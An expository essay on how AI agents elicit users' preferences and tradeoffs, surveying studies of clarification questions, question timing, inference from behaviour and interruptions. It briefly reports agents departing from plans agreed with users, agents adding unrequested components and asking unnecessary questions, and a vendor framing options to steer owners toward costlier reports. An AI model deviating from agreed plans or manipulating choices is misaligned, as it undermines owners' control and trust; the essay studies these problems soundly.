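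*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared asking about preferences with showing plans. In one example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. The researchers built 88 travel tasks with hidden tradeoffs like this and simulated the users. Given only the original request, a planner found a trip the user would accept in 12% of tasks. Adding the one correct tradeoff to the request raised this to 55%.

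When the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was limited to one kind of interaction at a time and ten units of user feedback per task, asking about preferences led to an acceptable trip in 22% of tasks, and showing plans that broke the original request led to one in 35%. Most of the improvement came from the first few reactions. But the model did about as well (31% to 36%) in ordinary agent software, where it could choose how to interact. Showing plans brought in many trips the user would accept, but also many the user would reject. The agent still had to work out why the user liked a plan, which was difficult. Even when told to test possible tradeoffs with pairs of plans, it ended with a meaningful one in only 28 of the 88 tasks.

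Checkpoints give the owner more information by letting them see a draft before paying for the next stage, but they also take more of the owner's time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' reports of failed delegation, describes a user who spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary components. The agent may still not follow a plan once the owner approves it. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user.

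### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent can't ask about a tradeoff unless it notices that it hasn't been told how to make it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

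Wen and colleagues tested three research agents on questions with details removed. When the user's preferences were missing, the agents asked about them in at most 2.1% of runs on any of the three benchmarks. When all the important details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two smaller models asked in at most 2%. More often, the agents stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

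Removing details from the requests didn't significantly reduce the share of citations that supported their claims, but the reports often answered a different question. One request concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Quality often fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing missing, perhaps because agents noticed only the larger gaps. Stating assumptions is still useful because it lets the owner correct them.

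Agents are especially unlikely to ask about missing constraints. *AM-Bench* estimates that fully answering every question agents asked would have raised their success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when the constraints were missing. Those constraints were mostly rules about access and permissions. An unstated budget is similar in that the agent can finish the work without encountering it.

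How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. In the benchmark, agents using NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while agents using the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The owner might therefore get more questions by changing the harness than by changing the model.

More capable models don't necessarily ask when they should. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) examined 62 simulated science tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed with full instructions but failed with altered ones. The model could ask for clarification, but in 59 of the tasks it asked nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that hints about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect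 on whether coding agents asked questions.

### Asking the right question in time

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. With full information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to find the gaps and ask about them, the best solved about 40%. On programming tasks, the best solved only about 10% when it had to ask, although all four had solved at least two thirds with full information.

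Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the request. The battery maker's agent might likewise discover only after starting work that the Portuguese figures are unreliable and that the owner has to decide whether to pay for better ones.

Other questions lose their value quickly. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents a missing piece of information at different points in a run. On one set of tasks with a missing goal, agents that never received the goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 40% of tasks. That rate was 78% when the goal arrived 10% of the way through the run, 50% when it arrived at 30%, and 39% when it arrived at 70%. Details about which data to use still helped until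 about halfway through.

In a separate test, the agents could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may have better timing. But the value of early information about goals probably depends more on the task than on the model, since work towards the wrong goal is hard to reuse.

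Training can teach agents to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model that learned to favour questions relevant to the task that users could answer. It helped a coding agent about as much as GPT-5 did while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. More questions often brought no further benefit and sometimes made results worse. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also found that training on one of two kinds of task improved an agent's questions on the other.

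### Changing the plan after the answer

Asking the user helps only if the agent acts on the answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents with new instructions 60% of the way through each of 165 web tasks. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the updated request in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Claude Haiku 4.5 met it in 38%, compared with 8%, but used about 44% more tokens on average, a much larger increase than for Opus.

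Agents may also accept an answer but keep parts of the old plan that it should have changed. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tests for this failure in writing, planning and coding. In a planning task, for example, a model might keep an earlier assumption about the budget after the user has corrected it. If the battery maker says an hour is worth 2 rather than 1, the agent should cut the planned work from 8 hours to 2. Shortening every chapter might not be the best way to do that.

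Most of these experiments removed a fact or an instruction. Trinh and colleagues accepted only gaps that had a single unambiguous answer. A user can look up or state such an answer, but an owner may never have considered how much an hour of the agent's time is worth.

### How often agents ask in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.

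The study counted how often Claude asked questions but not how often it should have, so its results may be compatible with the experiments in which agents rarely asked. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features that encourage planning may also affect the figures.

As users gain experience with agents, many seem to move from approving every step to watching and interrupting when necessary. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way takes less effort, but an interruption gives the agent less explicit information than an answer to a question.

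### Inferring tradeoffs from behaviour

If the agent could infer preferences from behaviour, the owner wouldn't have to state them. In one test by Dong and colleagues, an agent saw five of a traveller's earlier choices between flights that differed in eight respects, including price and number of stops. It could ask questions before predicting the traveller's next choice. Five choices are too few to determine exactly how much weight the traveller gives each of the eight, but the agent can use them to work out which questions are still worth asking.

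Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer goals from behaviour. Its central difficulty is that many different goals fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with what someone does in a fixed environment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, which fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour equally good. The problem becomes solvable if the person is fully rational and the agent can choose which tasks to set them. An agent uses the second condition when it asks the person to choose between carefully selected sample plans.

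People aren't fully rational, however. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who sees only behaviour can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even by preferring the simplest explanation. The observer also needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Suppose the owner always stops reports after one hour of coverage and one hour of fact-checking, when further work would still add value at a rate of 2 units per hour. The owner may value an hour elsewhere at 2 units and be right to stop. Or they may value it at 1 unit and underestimate by half what further work would add. Both owners would stop at the same point in every similar job, so the agent couldn't tell them apart by watching more reports. It should keep stopping after 2 hours for the first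 owner but suggest 8 hours to the second.

Impatience causes a similar problem. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that when people's preference for earlier rewards changes as those rewards get closer, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to determine the best plan for them.

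This matters less if the agent only has to imitate its owner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that inferred preferences can help a system copy someone even if they don't match the person's real intentions. But the agent would also copy its owner's mistakes.

### What an interruption means

A user may stop a run because they are short of money, satisfied or annoyed, and the action is the same in each case. If they are short of money, the next report should be cheaper, though perhaps only until the end of the month. If they are satisfied, the agent should stop at the same point next time. If they are annoyed because the agent covered the wrong countries, the next report might need different work and even a larger budget.

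An agent that treated every interruption as a sign that it had used too many resources would usually be wrong. In Anthropic's data, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

What a user does after interrupting an agent can help it infer the reason. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, separates corrections, rejections, failure reports and hard interruptions. In one session, a user asked for a change to a text file and interrupted when the agent started installing software. The user then repeated the request word for word, so the problem was fairly clearly the direction of the work. Someone who stops a run and closes the window leaves no such evidence. Letting a run continue is also ambiguous,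 because the user may not be watching.

A short question often resolves the ambiguity more easily than inference. When the owner stops a run, the agent could ask them to choose between "enough", "too expensive" and "wrong direction". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* similarly points out that telling someone you want coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it yourself for several days while they watch.

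### Unformed preferences and too many choices

Principals may not know their own tradeoffs. The Mars rover scientists didn't know theirs until they had seen some plans. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can still learn tradeoffs from people's reactions to specific options. But the simulated users in that study had fixed preferences from the start, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may form or change their preferences while looking at the options.

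The way an agent asks about tradeoffs may shape the answers. An owner offered reports that take 4, 8 or 12 hours may see 8 as moderate, while one offered 8, 16 or 24 may see it as the bare minimum. A vendor that charges by the token would gain from offering the longer reports. Showing the price of each report and including a very short one would reduce this influence but not remove it. If the agent doesn't ask, it makes the choice itself, and the owner may never learn that there was a choice.

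Long tasks also contain more choices than a user can easily review. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for examining long agent runs, describes 28 research runs that lasted 84 minutes on average. In each run, the agent produced about 170 documents and other items, deferred about 22 options and ruled out 6. Spending a minute on each deferred or rejected option would take the user almost half an hour per run.

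The agent probably doesn't need to ask about most of these choices. The value-of-information rule favours asking when the agent is uncertain and a mistake would be serious, and the agent can try many of the other choices and reverse them later. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent tool calls it sampled were irreversible actions. The battery maker's agent can add a section on Belgium and delete it later, but it should ask before buying the €400 database or emailing a competitor.

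Reversibility helps less with the agent's time, since deleting an unwanted section doesn't return the hours spent on it. But stopping is usually easier to reverse than continuing. In the example where an hour is worth 1 or 2, the agent could deliver a report after 2 hours and offer to work for 6 more. An owner who values an hour at 1 would accept, and one who values it at 2 would decline. Before subtracting the owner's time for reading the first version, the average gain would be 6, the same as if the agent had known the value from the start. This wouldn't work for a chapter that is worth nothing until the agent has spent four hours on it.

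To make that decision, the owner needs to know what the agent left undone. A note such as "The Portuguese sales figures come from one source, and checking them would take about two hours" gives the owner a specific choice, which "Further research is possible" does not. *Atlas* shows deferred and rejected options as branches beside the work the agent did, with the agent's recorded reason for each. Such a list can include only options the agent thought of. The two hours is also probably a low estimate, because agents tend to underestimate how much work remains.
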